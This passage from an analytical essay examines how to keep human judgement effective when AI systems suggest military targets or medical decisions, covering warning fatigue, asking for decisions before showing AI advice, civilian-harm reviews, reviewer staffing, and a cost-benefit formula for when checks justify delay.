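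One difficulty is technical, since every item has to keep its history as it passes between systems. A bigger problem is that people pay less attention to warnings they see often. Commanders reportedly set such warnings aside before the Minab strike. Warnings might work better if they depended on how quickly each kind of fact changes, since a runway stays in place for decades but a building can change hands in a week. It would also help if the officer could order a new satellite picture directly from the warning, because people are more likely to act on a doubt when they can see how to resolve it.

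Asking a person for her judgement before showing her the system's suggestion should prevent the suggestion from becoming her default. It also records her first answer, which her organisation can later compare with her final answer and the outcome to learn whether her private information tends to improve decisions.

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is not enough on its own. Everyone in the Mars experiment did this, including the group with no other help. Yet even the participants who had context or an explanation ended up agreeing with the AI in roughly 40 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, though some of them had presumably made the same mistake by themselves. People may also defend a first answer because they have committed themselves to it. First judgements also take effort, and an officer who has to write one for 200 targets a day will soon type the same few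 words each time. It probably makes sense to ask for them only on a sample of cases and on those where a mistake would be worst.

### Vetting, review and the cost of time

The remedies so far change what the decision-makers see, while target vetting and civilian-harm reviews bring in other people. A civilian-harm review, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, maps the civilian surroundings, assesses whether civilians are present and develops ways to strike with less risk to them. Reviewers can find context that no system holds by calling someone who knows the town, or by looking at a new picture without having a list of targets to finish. They add much less if they only consult the database that the targeting staff used.

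Neither check was compulsory before the Minab strike. Making both compulsory would stop a hurried staff from skipping them, but it would also require enough reviewers. If a review takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work. Ten reviewers working ten hours a day could finish in five days. Central Command's team had been cut to one reviewer, who would need 50 days.

One objection is that extra checks take time, which armies buy these systems to save. While staff vet a rocket launcher as a target, it can drive away or fire again, so a delay can kill people just as a mistaken strike can. A clinic that adds several minutes to each consultation will see fewer patients.

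The objection is right about some targets and wrong about others, and a little arithmetic shows which. Let q be the chance that the target is a mistake, and r the chance that a check would reveal this. Let H be the harm of striking a wrong target, d the chance that the delay lets a real target escape, and V the value of hitting it. The check is worth the delay if

q × r × H > (1 − q) × d × V

Suppose that 2 per cent of targets are mistakes and that a check reveals half of them. If a launcher has a 30 per cent chance of leaving during the check, the check is worth making only if a mistaken strike does at least 29 times as much harm as a successful one does good. For a barracks that has stood for twenty years, the chance of losing the target might be one in a thousand, and the check is worth making even if a mistaken strike does only a tenth as much harm as a successful one does good. This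 calculation leaves out the reviewers' time, but staffs can check fixed sites months before a war, when they have the most time to spare.

Some checks cause little delay. In the newer Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI Consult, although a closer comparison found consultations slightly longer with the tool. The model cost about four cents per patient. Phoning a liaison officer takes longer, but the software has also saved the caller some time. A commander could order staff to spend some of that time vetting fixed sites, and let them skip vetting only when a target is about to move or is firing on someone.
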